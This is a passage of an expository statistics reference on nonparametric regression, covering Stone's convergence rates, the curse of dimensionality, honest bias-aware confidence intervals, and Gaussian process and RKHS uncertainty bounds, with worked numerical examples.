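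Nearest-neighbour averaging also reaches the best rate under a slope bound. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, averages a number of neighbours proportional to n^(2s/(2s + d)), so the analyst must know the smoothness s. Restricting the outcomes to yes or no doesn't make the problem easier. *Multi-Observation Regression* (2018) states Stone's lower limit on the error for that case, with inputs spread evenly over a cube and a slope bound on the probability of a yes.

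Stone's theorem also covers estimates of derivatives. With a curvature bound and one feature, the error in the estimated slope of f* can shrink at the rate n^(−1/5), so halving that error takes 32 times as much data, compared with about 5.7 times for the function itself.

The speed of learning also depends on the type of noise. Huang and colleagues point out that Stone's setting has essentially Gaussian noise, so their faster rate for Lipschitz interpolation under uniform noise doesn't contradict his theorem.

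### Why many features need so much data

Stone's rate implies that halving the error requires 2^(2 + d/s) times as much data.

| Input features (d) | Slope bound (s = 1) | Curvature bound (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times | 5.7 times |
| 3 | 32 times | 11 times |
| 10 | 4,096 times | 128 times |

Halving the error requires 2² = 4 times as much data to average out the noise, even when fitting a straight line. Capturing the function in finer detail multiplies this by 2^(d/s), where d is the number of features and s is the number of bounded derivatives. Extra smoothness therefore offsets extra features. A function of ten features with ten bounded derivatives needs only 8 times the data, the same as a function of one feature with a bounded slope.

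The number of observations needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Suppose each of ten features runs from 0 to 1, and we want every possible input to have an observation within 0.1 of it in each feature. Each observation covers a cube of side 0.2, which is 0.2^10 of the space, so we need at least 5^10 observations, about 9.8 million. With one feature, five are enough. If "within 0.1" refers to straight-line distance, ten features require at least 3.9 billion observations.

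These counts do not account for noise. The one-feature example used 200 readings in each bin of width 0.1. With ten features there are ten billion cubes of side 0.1, so 200 readings in each would total two trillion readings.

The problem remains even when observations are exact. If we measure distance by the largest difference in any one feature, a function with slope at most 1 varies by at most 1 over the whole cube, so some constant is within 0.5 of it everywhere. With one feature, 2,000 well-placed observations reduce the worst-case error to 0.00025. With ten features, the same number cannot bring it below 0.23, because wherever we place them, some input is at least that far from every observation. In *Learning theory from first principles*, Bach (2020) calls this a typical example of the curse of dimensionality, Richard Bellman's 1950s name for such exponential growth in the observations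 needed, and says it is unavoidable when a slope bound is all we know.

### Counting the functions in a class

The same difficulty appears when we count the functions that a smoothness assumption allows. The covering number of a class at accuracy ε is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class is within ε of at least one of them. *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* (2024) defines the metric entropy as the base-2 logarithm of this number, which is roughly how many yes-or-no answers would identify a member of the class to within ε.

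For one feature, we can do the count by hand for the functions on [0, 1] that start at 0 and have slopes between −1 and 1. We divide the interval into steps of length ε and draw every zigzag path that starts at 0 and has slope 1 or −1 throughout each step. There are 2^(1/ε) of these paths, and every function in the class stays within ε of at least one of them. To find that path for a given function, we go up in a step if the function's value at the end of the step is at or above the path's current height, and down otherwise. The gap between the function and the path is then at most ε at the end of each step, and within a step it lies between its values at the two ends.

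At ε = 0.1 there are 1,024 paths, so ten yes-or-no answers identify a function. At ε = 0.05 there are about a million, and identifying one takes twenty answers. Covering the straight lines through zero with slopes between −1 and 1 takes only ten lines at ε = 0.1 and twenty at ε = 0.05, so doubling the accuracy requires just one more answer.

With more features, the number of answers grows like the number of cubes needed to fill the input space. *Efficient Regression in Metric Spaces via Approximate Lipschitz Extension* (2011) proves that functions with slope at most L and values between 0 and 1 have a covering number of at most (8/ε)^N, where N is the number of points needed to cover the inputs at a scale proportional to ε/L. On a cube with d features, N is on the order of (L/ε)^d. *Deep Neural Network Approximation Theory* (2019) contrasts this exponential dependence on d with the entropy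 of a ball of d-dimensional vectors, which grows only in proportion to d.

A class with larger entropy takes more data to learn. If a learner uses least squares to choose from a list of M functions, the choice adds a squared error of order σ²·log M/n. If the list is a cover of the class at accuracy ε, the total squared error is of order ε² + σ²·log M/n. For a slope bound, log M is about (1/ε)^d, and the two terms balance when ε is of order n^(−1/(2 + d)), which is Stone's rate for s = 1. For s bounded derivatives, log M is about (1/ε)^(d/s), and the same step gives the general rate.

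This derivation also shows how a problem can be easier than Stone's formula suggests. The formula gives the rate for the hardest function in the class, on inputs that fill the cube. If further knowledge about the inputs or the function makes the cover smaller, learning needs less data.

### Inputs that fill only part of the space

Recorded features often depend on each other. Floor area, number of rooms, window area and heating cost all rise together, so the flats on the market occupy a small part of the space of conceivable combinations. Bach's analysis of averages over cells shows what this is worth. Divide the input region into cells of diameter at most h, and let m be the number of cells where inputs can occur. If D is the diameter of the whole region and the noise never exceeds σ, the expected squared error, averaged over inputs, is at most

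L²h² + (8σ² + L²D²)·m/n.

The number of features does not appear in this limit. If the inputs fill a d-dimensional cube, m grows like (1/h)^d as the cells shrink. If they lie on a k-dimensional surface, such as a curve (k = 1) or a sheet (k = 2), m grows only like (1/h)^k, and the error shrinks at the rate n^(−1/(2 + k)) regardless of the number of features.

Suppose ten features all rise steadily with a single underlying quantity. The inputs then lie on a curve that enters a new cube of side 0.1 only when some feature crosses a multiple of 0.1. Each feature crosses at most nine such values, so the curve passes through at most 91 of the ten billion cubes. Halving the error takes 8 times the data instead of 4,096 times. The averaging method ignores empty cubes, so it doesn't need a description of the curve, but the analyst has to choose a cube size that suits the curve's dimension.

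Real inputs usually lie near, but not exactly on, a surface. If they scatter around it by a distance t, the number of occupied cells grows as it would for k-dimensional inputs while the cell width h is much larger than t. Once the cells are smaller than t, further gains in accuracy take as much data as they would in the full space. This may never matter if moderate accuracy is enough.

Predictors other than averages over cubes have this benefit too. Hong and colleagues consider input spaces in which the volume of a ball of radius r is proportional to r^k. They measure the size of a class of functions by the largest number of inputs at which its members can be above or below given levels, by a margin of ε, in every possible combination. For their averaged midpoint formula, this number is of order (L/ε)^k. They also prove that any slope-limited class that approximates every bounded function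 with slope at most L to within ε must have a size of at least this order.

### Functions built from simple parts

A function of many features may also have a simple structure even though the inputs fill the whole cube. The plainest example is a sum,

f*(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₀(x₁₀),

where each part has slope at most 1. Fit a sum of ten step functions by least squares, with 100 bins for each feature. The bias of each part is at most 0.005, so the total bias is at most 0.05. The fit has 991 free numbers, and the average variance it adds at the observed inputs is σ² times 991/n. With σ = 1 and 200,000 readings, the total typical error is about 0.087, the same as for 2,000 readings of a function of one feature. Ten times the features cost a hundred times the data, and halving the error again takes only 8 times more.

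The saving depends on the true function being a sum of one-feature functions. If it is x₁·x₂, and inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best such sum has a root-mean-square approximation error of 1/12, about 0.083.

Composition allows the features to interact. Suppose nine functions of two variables together combine the ten features. For example, one function combines floor area with the number of rooms, another combines age with condition, and a third combines the two results. Let each function take values between 0 and 1 and have slope at most 1, where the distance between two inputs is the larger of the differences in their two variables. If we replace each function with an approximation that is within δ of it, the errors add up along each chain of functions. A chain contains at most nine functions, so the final value is within 9δ of the true value.

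Covering each part at accuracy ε/9 is enough to cover all such functions at accuracy ε. Each part has only two variables, so its entropy is of the order (9/ε)², and nine parts have nine times as much. The total grows like (1/ε)² instead of (1/ε)^10. By the balance used above, the error shrinks like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times the data. The learner doesn't have to know which features go together. Ten features can be arranged in such a scheme in 34,459,425 ways, and allowing for all of them adds about 25 yes-or-no answers to the entropy, which is negligible.

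This argument covers the number of readings but not the computing time. Searching a list of that size is infeasible, so a usable method has to find the parts another way. Hong and colleagues note that neural networks with frozen hidden layers, which learn only how to combine fixed features, approximate composed functions at a strictly worse rate than networks that learn every layer. Therefore, only methods that can adapt to the structure can learn from fewer readings.

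### When an average over typical inputs is enough

A modest average accuracy can take far fewer examples than Stone's formula suggests, even when the function has no special structure. With standard Gaussian inputs in 100 dimensions, two random inputs are typically about 14 units apart, so a function with a slope of at most 1 could differ by as much as 14 between them. Yet the variance of any such function is at most 1. If the function depends a little on every feature, their effects mostly cancel, and if it depends strongly on a few features, it can change only as much as those few do.

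For Gaussian inputs, a polynomial of degree m can approximate any function of slope at most 1 with an average squared error of at most 1/(m + 1). In *Entropy and Learning of Lipschitz Functions under Log-Concave Measures*, Bizeul and Klartag (2025) use this to learn such functions from n readings of d features. They fit a polynomial by least squares, with a degree that depends on n and d. The average squared error is of the order log d/log n, and they use the entropy of the function class to prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

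About d^(c/ε) readings are enough to reach an average squared error of ε, for some constant c. For a fixed ε, this number grows only as a power of the number of features, while the number that nearest-neighbour methods need grows exponentially. But halving ε squares the number of readings, a much larger increase than Stone's formula gives for any fixed d. The two results are hard to compare directly because Stone lets n grow without limit while d stays fixed, whereas Bizeul and Klartag take d to be large and n to be less than exponential in d. Their guarantee also starts only at n = d^5, which is ten billion readings for 100 features.

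## Confidence intervals that allow for the largest possible bias

A firm that quotes an average price often wants to give a 95 per cent confidence interval with it, a range calculated to contain the true average in 95 per cent of repeated samples. The standard formula is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary from one sample to the next, so the interval allows for noise but not for bias, which is the same in every sample.

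Suppose the firm has 100 sales spread evenly between 80 and 120 m² and fits a straight line to them to estimate the average price at 100 m². Individual prices scatter by 30,000 euros, so the standard error is 3,000 euros and the 95 per cent interval extends 5,880 euros either way. In the invented market, average prices follow a curve that bends downwards, and the line is on average 1,600 euros too low at 100 m². The interval therefore contains the true average in about 92 per cent of samples instead of 95. Collecting more sales in the same range makes this worse. With 1,600 sales, the standard error falls to 750 euros but the bias stays at 1,600, so the interval contains the true average only 43 per cent of the time.

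### From a curvature bound to a worst-case bias

Armstrong and Kolesár (2018), in *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression*, keep the estimate and widen the interval by just enough to cover any bias a smoothness assumption permits. The analyst picks the assumption, usually a bound M on the curvature (written C earlier), and then works out the largest bias any function within the bound could produce.

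For a fitted line, the estimate at an input x₀ is a weighted sum of the observed outcomes, Σ w_i·y_i. Least squares makes the weights add up to 1 and balance around x₀, so that Σ w_i·(x_i − x₀) = 0. If f* were a straight line, the estimate would therefore have no bias. Now split f* into its tangent at x₀ and a remainder. The tangent contributes no bias, and the curvature bound limits the size of the remainder at x_i to M·(x_i − x₀)²/2. If no weight is negative, the bias is at most

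(M/2) · Σ w_i·(x_i − x₀)²,

and the parabola M·(x − x₀)²/2 has exactly this bias. Under a slope bound L, the same reasoning for a weighted average gives L·Σ w_i·|x_i − x₀|.

For the 100 flats, each weight is 1/100 and the average squared distance from 100 m² is about 133. With M = 24, the worst-case bias is 12 × 133, or about 1,600 euros. The firm's actual bias equals the worst case because the invented price curve is a parabola with curvature 24. Like the midpoint's guarantee, the worst-case bias for a given M depends only on the sizes of the flats, not on their prices.

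### The corrected critical value

Suppose an estimate is 10, with a standard error of 1 and a worst-case bias of 0.5, so the ratio of worst-case bias to standard error is t = 0.5. Measured in standard errors, the estimate's error is then approximately normal with variance 1 and an unknown mean between −0.5 and 0.5. If the mean is 0.5, the usual interval of ±1.96 standard errors contains the truth with probability Φ(1.46) − Φ(−2.46), or 92 per cent, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

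Armstrong and Kolesár restore 95% coverage by replacing 1.96 with the 95% quantile of |N(t, 1)|, the absolute value of a normal variable with mean t and variance 1. For t = 0.5 this quantile is 2.18, so the interval runs from 7.82 to 12.18.

A simpler correction adds the bias of 0.5 to 1.96, which gives ±2.46. This interval is longer than necessary because the bias cannot go in both directions at once, as Armstrong and Kolesár (2017) point out in *Optimal inference in a class of regression models*. If the estimate is 0.5 too high on average, the ±2.18 interval lies entirely above the truth in 4.6 per cent of samples and entirely below it in 0.4 per cent. The ±2.46 interval allows for the full bias in both directions and covers the truth at least 97 per cent of the time.

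| Worst-case bias divided by standard error (t) | Lowest coverage of the usual interval | Corrected critical value | Bias added outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 2.18 | 2.46 |
| 0.71 | 89% | 2.36 | 2.67 |
| 1 | 83% | 2.65 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 48% | 3.64 | 3.96 |

With a worst-case bias of 1 instead of 0.5, the usual interval contains the true value as little as 83 per cent of the time, and the corrected interval runs from 7.35 to 12.65. For larger t, the critical value is almost exactly t + 1.64, because nearly all the misses are then on one side.

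Coverage falls as the bias grows in either direction, so an interval that reaches 95 per cent at the worst-case bias reaches at least 95 per cent for every function within the bound. Statisticians call such an interval honest, a term that goes back to a 1989 paper by Ker-Chau Li. The more common guarantee is weaker. For each fixed function, coverage approaches 95 per cent as data accumulate, but the amount of data needed may depend on the unknown function. Dodin (2020) explains in *Optimized Inference in Regression Kink Designs* that with an honest interval, one sample size is large enough for all permitted functions. Honest intervals cover the truth more often than required when the bias is below the worst case. In the example, the ±2.18 interval covers it 97 per cent of the time if the bias is zero.

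The ratio t depends on the width of the data window. If the s-th derivative is bounded, the width that best balances bias against noise makes the squared standard error 2s times the squared worst-case bias, so t = 1/√(2s) regardless of M, the noise or the sample size. This gives t = 0.5 and a critical value of 2.18 under a curvature bound (s = 2), and t = 0.71 and a critical value of 2.36 under a slope bound (s = 1). For the model with ten bins and 2,000 readings, the honest interval is ±0.17, compared with ±0.14 if one ignores the bias. A slightly wider window would give the shortest interval, but Armstrong and Kolesár find that the gain is only about 1 per cent.

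### Older ways of dealing with the bias

Undersmoothing means choosing a window so narrow that the bias is negligible next to the noise, and then using 1.96 as usual. If the analyst in the example halves the window, the worst-case bias under a curvature bound falls from 0.5 to 0.125, while the standard error rises from 1 to 1.41. The usual interval now covers the truth almost 95 per cent of the time, but it is ±2.77 instead of ±2.18. The relative gap widens as data accumulate, because undersmoothed intervals shrink at a slower rate than the best possible.

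Armstrong and Kolesár argue that an analyst who undersmooths still relies on a value of M, because the window implies one at any given sample size, even though the bias for any fixed M becomes negligible as the sample grows. In the example, the interval from the halved window has at least 94 per cent coverage only if the curvature stays below about 3.3 times M. An analyst who states that limit explicitly can report ±2.67, which is shorter and has the same 94 per cent guarantee for the same functions.

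The other traditional remedy is to estimate the bias from the curvature in the data and subtract it. The curvature estimate is noisy, so the corrected interval often has poor coverage unless the analyst also widens it to allow for that noise, as Calonico, Cattaneo and Titiunik proposed in 2014. With the window that minimises the worst-case squared error, the widened intervals have a lowest coverage of 93 to 95 per cent but are about 30 per cent longer than the honest ones, or about ±2.8 in the example.

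Choosing the weights directly can shorten the interval a little more. Dodin estimates how much a function's slope changes at a threshold, and uses a numerical optimiser to find the weights that give the shortest honest interval. The resulting intervals are about 6 per cent shorter than honest intervals around fitted lines.

### Simulated curves

Armstrong and Kolesár compared the methods on three artificial curves, each in a version with maximum curvature 2 and a version with maximum curvature 6. They drew 500 noisy readings at points between −1 and 1, estimated the curve's value at 0, and repeated this 50,000 times. With M set to the true maximum curvature, the honest intervals covered the true value in about 95 per cent of runs on every curve.

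When the true bound was 6 and the assumed bound was 2, coverage fell to between 75 and 78 per cent. This matches the formula, because tripling the curvature raises t from 0.5 to 1.5, and a critical value of 2.18 then covers only 75 per cent. When the true bound was 2 and the assumed bound was 6, coverage was nearly 97 per cent and the intervals were 25 per cent longer than necessary. As with the bins, overstating the bound does less harm than understating it. If the analyst chooses the window to suit the assumed M, the interval's length grows only with the fifth root of M.

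The standard methods did much worse, mainly because the usual formulas choose the window from an estimate of the curvature at the point of interest. On one of the curves with curvature 6, the line should have used readings within about 0.23 of zero, but the default window in a widely used package averaged 0.62. The curve bends one way within 0.25 of zero and the other way beyond, so a line fitted over the wider window missed the bend near zero. The bias was more than four standard errors, and the bias-corrected interval contained the true value in 0.1 per cent of runs. With a window chosen for the worst case, the bias-corrected interval contained the true value in about 94 per cent of runs, but it was about 25 per cent longer than the honest interval.

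These curves were chosen to be difficult, with curvature at its maximum everywhere. They do not show how often the default method fails on real data, but they do show that a curvature below 6 is not enough to make it reliable.

### The Head Start data

In 1965 the US government helped the 300 poorest counties apply for money from Head Start, a new programme for poor children. The economists Jens Ludwig and Douglas Miller compared counties on either side of this cutoff to estimate the help's effect on child mortality from causes that Head Start's health services addressed. If mortality would otherwise vary smoothly with a county's poverty rate, a jump at the cutoff measures that effect. Ludwig and Miller fitted one line on each side, using counties within 9, 18 or 36 percentage points of the cutoff. The estimated effects were −1.90, −1.20 and −1.11 deaths per 100,000 children, which are large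 reductions compared with the average of 2.15 in counties without the help.

Their significance tests ignored bias. For each window, Armstrong and Kolesár calculated the value of M that would make that window the best choice, then the honest interval for that M. They also tried a rule of thumb that estimates M from the data.

| Curvature bound M | Window (percentage points) | Estimated effect | Honest 95% interval | Permitted departure from a straight line over 10 points |
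|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0014 | 36 | −1.11 | −2.22 to −0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.0074 | 18 | −1.20 | −2.72 to 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 0.040 | 9 | −1.90 | −4.14 to 0.35 | 2.0 |
| 0.299 | 4 | −3.17 | −6.35 to 0.01 | 15 |

The last column, M·10²/2, is the largest departure from a straight line that M allows over ten points of poverty, in deaths per 100,000, which makes it easier to judge whether M is plausible. The widest window is the best choice only if mortality departs from a straight line by no more than 0.07 over that range, a strong assumption for a rate that averages about 2. The rule of thumb is very cautious. It allows a departure of 15, seven times the average rate, and gives an interval nearly three times as wide as the one for the smallest M.

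Armstrong and Kolesár conclude that the uncertainty is much greater than Ludwig and Miller reported, unless one is very optimistic about smoothness. However, the estimate grows as the window narrows, and if counties closer to the cutoff get more weight, the interval for M = 0.299 becomes −5.98 to −0.32, which excludes zero. Whether the effect exists is therefore a close call, and its size is very uncertain.

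### What honesty costs in missed effects

A wider interval rules out fewer wrong values. Freeman (2026), in *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals*, measures this loss with the "dead zone", the set of true effects that an honest interval cannot be guaranteed to distinguish from the value under test, such as zero. Without sampling noise, the dead zone's half-width is twice the worst-case bias B. Bias can move the estimate towards zero by B, and the interval must then extend another B towards zero in case the bias was in the opposite direction.

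For the firm's 80–120 m² window, B is 1,600 euros, so the dead zone extends 3,200 euros on either side of any price it wants to test. More sales in the same window do not shrink the dead zone, so no number of them is enough to reliably detect a difference of 3,200 euros or less. To detect a difference of 6,400 euros with a given probability, the firm needs about four times as many sales as it would if it knew the bias to be zero.

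The dead zone can shrink if the window narrows as data accumulate. With the best window under a curvature bound, the worst-case bias is always half a standard error, so the dead zone extends one standard error either side of zero and shrinks as the standard error does. Freeman distinguishes three cases by how fast the bias bound shrinks. If it shrinks faster than the standard error, allowing for bias eventually causes no loss of power. If both shrink at the same rate, the loss is limited. If the bound shrinks more slowly or not at all, the interval loses all ability to detect effects about the size of the standard error. No other honest interval avoids this loss when the data cannot separate bias from effect. For smooth curves, a test built for one particular difference can have slightly more power inside the dead zone, but the gain near zero is tiny.

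Freeman applies this to David Lee's data on US House elections to estimate how much a narrow win adds to a party's vote share at the next election. The estimate is 5.85 percentage points. The honest interval, from 2.69 to 9.01, is 18 per cent wider than the usual one. The worst-case bias is 0.89 points, and the dead zone extends 1.78 points, less than a third of the estimate.

In a study of a French tax cut, the bias bound limits how far profits could have departed from their previous trend without the cut, so it does not shrink with more data. The estimated effect on profits is 0.196, about ten standard errors from zero. If one allows a departure 1.23 times as large as the biggest seen before the cut, an effect of that size might not be detectable. The observed interval includes zero only when the allowed departure reaches about 1.75 times the biggest earlier one. The thresholds differ because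 the first allows for bias that could have hidden the effect, while the second starts from the estimate obtained. Freeman recommends reporting the dead zone next to the interval, since it cannot be worked out from the endpoints alone.

### Reading and reporting an interval that depends on M

No method can estimate M from the data and keep 95 per cent coverage for every function within the bound, so the analyst has to choose a value and justify it. Armstrong and Kolesár (2020), in *Simple and honest confidence intervals in nonparametric regression*, advise using knowledge of the problem where possible and showing results for a range of plausible values. *Honest inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, the manual for the RDHonest software that carries out their method, compares showing this range to presenting a regression table whose columns include different sets of control variables.

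When there is no prior knowledge of the curvature, Armstrong and Kolesár's rule of thumb can be used to choose a starting value for M. It fits a fourth-degree polynomial to all the data, separately on each side of a cutoff if there is one, and sets M to the polynomial's largest curvature. This works only under the extra assumption that the function's curvature near the point of interest does not exceed M. In the simulations, the resulting intervals covered the true value in 94 to 96 per cent of runs, but were 8 to 29 per cent longer than those with the correct M. Other rules are just as defensible. Imbens and Wager, for example, fit a quadratic and multiply its curvature by a factor such as 2 or 4.

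We can also find the value of M at which the conclusion changes. If we keep the window and the estimate fixed, the worst-case bias grows in proportion to M. In Lee's election data the rule of thumb gives M = 0.143, and the honest interval first includes zero at about M = 0.58, four times as large. For Head Start, with more weight on counties near the cutoff, the rule of thumb gives 0.299 and the interval includes zero from about 0.45, only one and a half times as large. If M were twice the rule-of-thumb value, the interval would therefore still exclude zero for the election data but not for Head Start.

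The analyst should choose the main value of M before seeing the intervals. Armstrong and Kolesár warn that if the results for several values influence the final choice of window, the interval may cover the truth less than 95 per cent of the time, even when the estimate has no bias.

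## Gaussian processes, where smoothness is a probability distribution

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, whereas an honest interval treats every function within the curvature bound as possible and every other function as impossible. Once some of the function's values are known, the process gives a prediction with a standard deviation at every other input. Graziani and Ngom (2025), in *Kernel Model Validation*, suggest picturing a function as a sum of waves whose heights come from normal distributions, so each draw of heights gives a new function. Formally, the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution.

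The analyst specifies this distribution with a mean and a kernel k(x, x'), which is the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. Suppose the firm, before seeing any sales, expects an average price of 290,000 euros at every floor area, with a standard deviation s of 60,000. The most common kernel is the squared exponential,

k(x, x') = s²·exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)),

where r is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is the length scale, which sets how far apart two inputs can be before their values are nearly unrelated. With ℓ = 30 m², the average prices at 100 and 110 m² have a correlation of 0.95, and those at 100 and 190 m² a correlation of 0.01.

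The slope of such a function at any input is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s/ℓ, here 2,000 euros per square metre. A slope steeper than 3,200 in either direction therefore has a probability of 11 per cent, whereas a slope bound of 3,200 would rule it out. Other kernels produce periodic functions, or sums of functions that each depend on one feature. Some kernels compare features that a neural network extracts from the inputs instead of the inputs themselves.

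### The same observation, different uncertainty

Functions drawn with the squared exponential kernel have derivatives of every order, which is a strong assumption. The Matérn family of kernels relaxes this assumption through a parameter ν. A function drawn with a Matérn kernel can be differentiated k times for any whole number k less than ν. With ν = 1/2 it is continuous but has no derivative anywhere, with ν = 3/2 it has one derivative, and with ν = 5/2 it has two. As ν grows, the kernel approaches the squared exponential.

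The choice of kernel affects how much one observation reduces uncertainty about nearby values. With a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1, a length scale of 1 and a single noiseless observation y₁, the prediction at x is ρ·y₁ and the remaining variance is 1 − ρ², where ρ is the prior correlation between the function's values at x and at the observed point. At distance 0.5, the squared exponential kernel gives ρ = exp(−0.125) ≈ 0.88 and a remaining standard deviation of 0.47, while the Matérn-1/2 kernel gives ρ = exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61 and a remaining standard deviation of 0.80.

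| Kernel | Correlation at distance r | Derivatives | Remaining s.d. at r = 0.1 | At r = 0.5 | At r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn-1/2 | e^(−r) | none | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Matérn-3/2 | (1 + √3·r)·e^(−√3·r) | one | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Matérn-5/2 | (1 + √5·r + 5r²/3)·e^(−√5·r) | two | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| Squared exponential | e^(−r²/2) | all | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.99 |

The observation is the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the assumption. They are largest close to the data, where halving a small distance halves the remaining standard deviation under the squared exponential kernel but only divides it by about 1.4 under Matérn-1/2. Two length scales away, the observation barely reduces the standard deviation under any of the four kernels.

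With many observations, write y for the list of observed values minus the prior mean m, K for the matrix of kernel values between every pair of observed inputs, and k(x) for the list of kernel values between x and the observed inputs. If each reading has independent Gaussian noise of variance v, the prediction μ(x) and its variance σ²(x), which statisticians call the posterior mean and variance, are

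μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ(K + vI)⁻¹y,
σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + vI)⁻¹k(x),

where I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the observations, as with a fitted line. The variance starts at its prior value and falls by the amount the observations explain.

For the flats, the firm knows that average prices are 278,800 euros at 90 m² and 318,800 at 110 m². The squared exponential kernel with the settings above predicts 299,200 euros at 100 m², with a 95 per cent interval of ±9,200. The Matérn-1/2 kernel predicts nearly the same price, 298,300, but with an interval of ±66,700. The slope bound of 3,200 gave a range from 286,800 to 310,800. The true average is 300,000.

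The formula for σ²(x) contains the observed inputs but not the observed values. If the price at 110 m² had been 342,800 euros, the slope bound would leave a single possible price at 100 m², because the two known prices would differ by as much as the bound allows. The Gaussian process interval would still be ±9,200. The observed prices affect its width only if the firm also uses them to choose s, ℓ or the noise variance.

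### From a probability to a bound

The same kernel can also set a hard limit. Each kernel comes with a set of functions, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space or RKHS, and with a measure of size and roughness for each function in the set, the RKHS norm ‖f‖. For the Matérn-1/2 kernel with one input and unit variance and length scale,

‖f‖² = ½ ∫ (f(x)² + f'(x)²) dx,

with the integral over the whole line. The first term measures size and the second roughness. A ripple of the same height that oscillates ten times as fast adds about a hundred times as much to the second term.

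For other kernels, the function can be split into patterns, from slow to fast. *Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* (2026) gives the general formula. If f contains pattern j with weight w_j, and pattern j has variance λ_j under the kernel, then ‖f‖² is the sum of w_j²/λ_j over all patterns. Fast patterns have tiny variances under smooth kernels, so even a little fast oscillation makes the norm large.

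A limit B on the norm implies one of the smoothness conditions from the start of this reference, and the kernel determines which one. With unit variance, a function whose squared exponential norm is at most B has slope at most B/ℓ. Under the Matérn-1/2 kernel, the same limit gives only Hölder smoothness with α = 1/2, so steep rises over short distances remain possible.

The norm gives an error bound. For noise-free observations and a function f* in the RKHS,

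|f*(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·σ(x), with β = ‖f*‖.

Here σ(x) is the standard deviation of the Gaussian process's prediction at x. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) explains that σ(x) connects the two theories because it is exactly the largest error the prediction can make at x for any function of norm 1. Doubling the function doubles its norm and the error, so the error for a function of norm 2 is at most 2σ(x).

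The prediction from the observations accounts for part of ‖f*‖, so a smaller β is enough. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) shows that ‖f*‖² equals the squared norm of the prediction plus the squared norm of the prediction's error. Suppose the only observation is y₁ = 1 and the analyst knows that ‖f*‖ is at most 2. The prediction has norm 1, which leaves β = √(4 − 1) = 1.73. At distance 0.5 from the observed input, f* then lies between 0.07 and 1.70 under the squared exponential kernel, and between −0.77 and 1.98 under Matérn-1/2.

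Although the probability distribution and the norm limit share a kernel, they are different assumptions. A function drawn with the Matérn-1/2 kernel has no derivative, so its norm under that kernel is infinite. In general, according to *Gaussian Process Bandits with Paired Auxiliary Observations* (2026), the Matérn RKHS consists of functions with ν + d/2 derivatives in an averaged sense, where d is the number of features. For functions with a finite norm, and a penalty on the norm that shrinks suitably as n grows, the largest error of the fitted function falls like

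(log n / n)^(ν/(2ν + d)),

which is Stone's rate with ν in place of s. With one feature, and ignoring the logarithm, halving the error takes 16 times the data for ν = 1/2 and 5.3 times for ν = 5/2.

Noise adds a second source of error, which the interval must also account for. Suppose the single observation has noise of variance 0.25. Under the squared exponential kernel, the prediction at distance 0.5 becomes 0.71·y₁, with variance 0.377. Noise contributes 0.125 of this variance. The other 0.252 is the squared bias averaged over the functions in the prior, and it also equals the squared worst-case bias for functions of norm 1. *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) discusses both the average-case and worst-case interpretations. An analyst who prefers a guarantee for every function of norm at most 1 can apply Armstrong and Kolesár's method directly. The standard error is 0.353 and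 the worst-case bias is 0.502, which gives an honest interval of ±1.08, compared with ±1.20 for the Gaussian process.

All of this needs a value for B. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) assumes B is known, as much of the literature does, to get bounds that hold at every input at once. But *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) notes that B is rarely known, and that guessing it invalidates the guarantees in uses such as safe optimisation.

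### When the likelihood chooses the length scale

Most users set the length scale by maximum marginal likelihood, which picks the value that makes the observed data most probable. *Can We Trust Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification from Gaussian Process Priors* (Hadji and Szábo, 2019) shows that, for the squared exponential kernel and functions with a limited number of derivatives, the resulting 95 per cent credible sets do not contain the true function 95 per cent of the time.

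They studied an idealised regression problem in which the analyst observes every wave coefficient of the function with noise of standard deviation 1/√n. Their version of the squared exponential prior gives the i-th coefficient variance e^(−i/a)/a, where a larger a corresponds to a shorter length scale. This variance falls exponentially with i, but the coefficients of a function with a limited number of derivatives can fall much more slowly, as a power of i.

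Suppose the true function's i-th coefficient is i^(−3/2) and n = 1,000. By a rough calculation, the likelihood is then highest when a is about 1.25. At that value, the prior standard deviation of the 20th coefficient is 0.0003, but its true value is 0.011, nearly forty times as large. The data cannot correct this, because the noise in each observed coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.032. The posterior for the 20th coefficient, and for every later one, is therefore tightly concentrated around zero. The error bound with the RKHS norm doesn't help either, since this function's norm under the kernel is infinite.

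Hadji and Szábo prove that if the true function is "self-similar", meaning its coefficients keep falling at a steady power rate, the probability that the 95 per cent set contains it tends to zero as n grows. Widening the set by any factor that grows more slowly than √(log n) doesn't prevent this. For very smooth functions, whose coefficients fall exponentially, a constant factor is enough.

They propose two corrections. One multiplies the radius of the set by a constant times log n, which restores coverage for a broad class of functions. The other changes the radius only by a constant factor and multiplies the fitted a by log n, which shortens the length scale, much as undersmoothing narrows a window.

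To see whether the problem also arises in ordinary regression, they simulated noisy readings of a curve with coefficients i^(−3/2)·cos(i) and repeated the experiment 100 times. The table shows how often pointwise 95 per cent intervals contained the true value.

| Method | Coverage at the curve's peak, n = 100 | At the peak, n = 1,000 | At x = 0.25, n = 1,000 | Average width, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
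| Likelihood chooses a | 1% | 0% | 57% | 0.18 |
| Interval widened by log n | 96% | 100% | 100% | 1.25 |
| Fitted a multiplied by log n | 35% | 50% | 97% | 0.43 |

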